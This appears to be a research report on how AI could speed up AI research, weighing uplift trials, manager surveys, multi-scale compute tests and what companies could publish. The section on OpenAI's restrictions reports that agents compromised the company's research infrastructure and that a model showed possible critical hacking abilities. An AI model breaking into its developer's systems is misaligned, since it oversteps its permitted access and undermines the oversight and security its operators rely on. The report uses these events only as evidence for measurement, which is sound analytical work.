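Trials can measure how much a rise in capability adds to research by giving people models of different capability. The closest example so far is METR's pilot, which found a 1.8-fold speed-up from a newer model. Cunningham and colleagues ask for more trials of this kind because most uplift studies compare AI with no AI, which doesn't show how much a further rise in capability would add.

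If the two models in such a trial were ten ECI points apart, a 1.8-fold speed-up would equal about 6 per cent per point. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, research effort would rise by about 3 per cent per point, compared with the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires. Such trials need skilled participants but not a frontier training run's worth of extra research chips, so they cost much less than reallocating a company's resources. However, tasks short enough for a trial leave out most of the work of choosing a research direction.

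Surveying managers would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. In principle, the answers would reveal the elasticity in the same way as the four groups of teams. But the managers would have to be implausibly precise, because if researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by 1.33 when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 1.46 when it is 2.

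Questions about larger changes separate the possibilities better, but people have less experience to base their answers on. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast with abundant AI labour and limited compute, and stressed how uncertain they were. If those figures were the most that unlimited labour could achieve, equal weights would put the elasticity anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. Managers' answers would be most useful for deciding which experiments to run.

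The last design tests the same improvement in training runs of several sizes. It shows whether the improvement saves the same proportion of compute at each size, and so whether better methods could keep raising capability without larger runs. Tests at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent of a frontier run's compute use about 1.1 per cent of it in total. A company could therefore test 90 improvements at all three sizes with the compute of one frontier run, plus the compute needed to test the old method for comparison.

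Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a leading company could easily run these tests. It would still have to extrapolate by a factor of 100 to full size, where Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations could check the result. The tests also start from known improvements, so they can't measure how much compute the search for improvements needs. Even so, this design offers the most information for the compute it uses, because it addresses a specific disagreement and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of research output.

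### OpenAI's restrictions as a natural experiment

Events sometimes change one input without anyone running an experiment. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

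In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that, for every 100 chips allocated beforehand, Astra's number fell from about 25 to 10 and the other models' number rose from about 75 to 88, so the total fell by only about two.

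This is good evidence that a company can move chips from one model to another within days, so a rule that restricts work on one class of model may do little to reduce a company's total research compute. OpenAI also says its researchers described finding other uses for the chips.

The August episode doesn't show how much progress the redirected chips produced. Researchers might learn almost as much from an experiment on an older model as from one on Astra, or almost nothing, and OpenAI published no measure of research output for those weeks. The starting point was also unusual, because the July restrictions were already in force and most of the Astra work between 20 July and 6 August was meant to test safety and security improvements. The episode also can't show how easily labour replaces compute, because total compute hardly changed.

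The July shutdown is more promising for that purpose, since compute for reinforcement learning fell while the staff stayed. OpenAI could compare the teams that depended on the container service with teams that didn't. Suppose the affected teams lost half their compute and their output fell by 40 per cent, while output elsewhere fell by 10 per cent for unrelated reasons. The affected teams would then have produced a third less than expected, which implies that a 1 per cent cut in compute reduces output by about 0.6 per cent.

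That figure would probably be too high, because the affected teams also lost time rebuilding their workflows. Whitfill's remedy for selection bias requires an event that changes compute but is unrelated to the quality of the algorithms. Neither episode quite qualifies, because agents capable of compromising OpenAI's systems prompted the July shutdown and Astra's apparent hacking ability prompted the August limits. A late chip delivery or a power failure would be a better test, if a company recorded what its researchers achieved before and after.

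### What companies could publish

Companies already have some of the missing information in their accounts and planning systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider three unknowns the most important: how fast efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending divides among inputs, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, and rate how easily companies could collect each one and how sensitive it would be. The table combines the requests most relevant to the feedback.

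| Data | What it would help to estimate | Public data that Cunningham and colleagues found by September 2026 | Sensitivity according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains, with the training compute behind them | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Outsiders' estimates, uncertain since 2024 | Low to moderate for efficiency gains |
| How compute divides among uses | Weight of experiments and of AI researchers | Estimates for a few companies, with almost nothing on AI researchers | High |
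| Compute's share of research spending | Weight of compute relative to staff | Rough estimates | Moderate |
| Researchers by team and seniority | Growth of research labour | Mostly total staff numbers | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys about AI | Uplift | Several surveys | Low |

The companies have mostly released the kinds of data that reveal least to competitors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported measures of staff productivity and AI use. METR (2026) calls the recent releases useful but says companies could release many more facts.

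Published figures often leave out a number needed to use them. For example, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used by coding agents but didn't publish the share itself. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.1 to 10 per cent. If the same shares applied to research spending, Cunningham and colleagues' spending method would estimate a ten times larger effect of a better model on research effort in the second case.

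Companies have commercial and safety reasons to withhold this information. Commercially, a breakdown of compute reveals how many chips a company has and how productive its research is, and salaries or targets could expose its strategy. On safety, details of successful methods could speed up other developers, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. A list of what agents may do without approval could also expose weak points in security. Companies could use either kind of reason as an excuse, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention.

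Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies, but they would not reveal the separate effects of compute, staff and efficiency, which all rise together across the industry. Separating these effects requires differences between companies or teams, such as one that gained chips while another gained staff. Independent analysts would therefore need confidential access to each company's figures and a way to check them. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

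Even good data could miss a turning point. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does nearly all research tasks, but progress is held up until people do the last one, such as setting the overall direction. Measures of automation would be high without any acceleration. If AI later took over that last task, the measures would barely change, even though progress might speed up enormously. Companies would be more likely to notice this change if they repeated the same experiment with each new model, with and without human direction.
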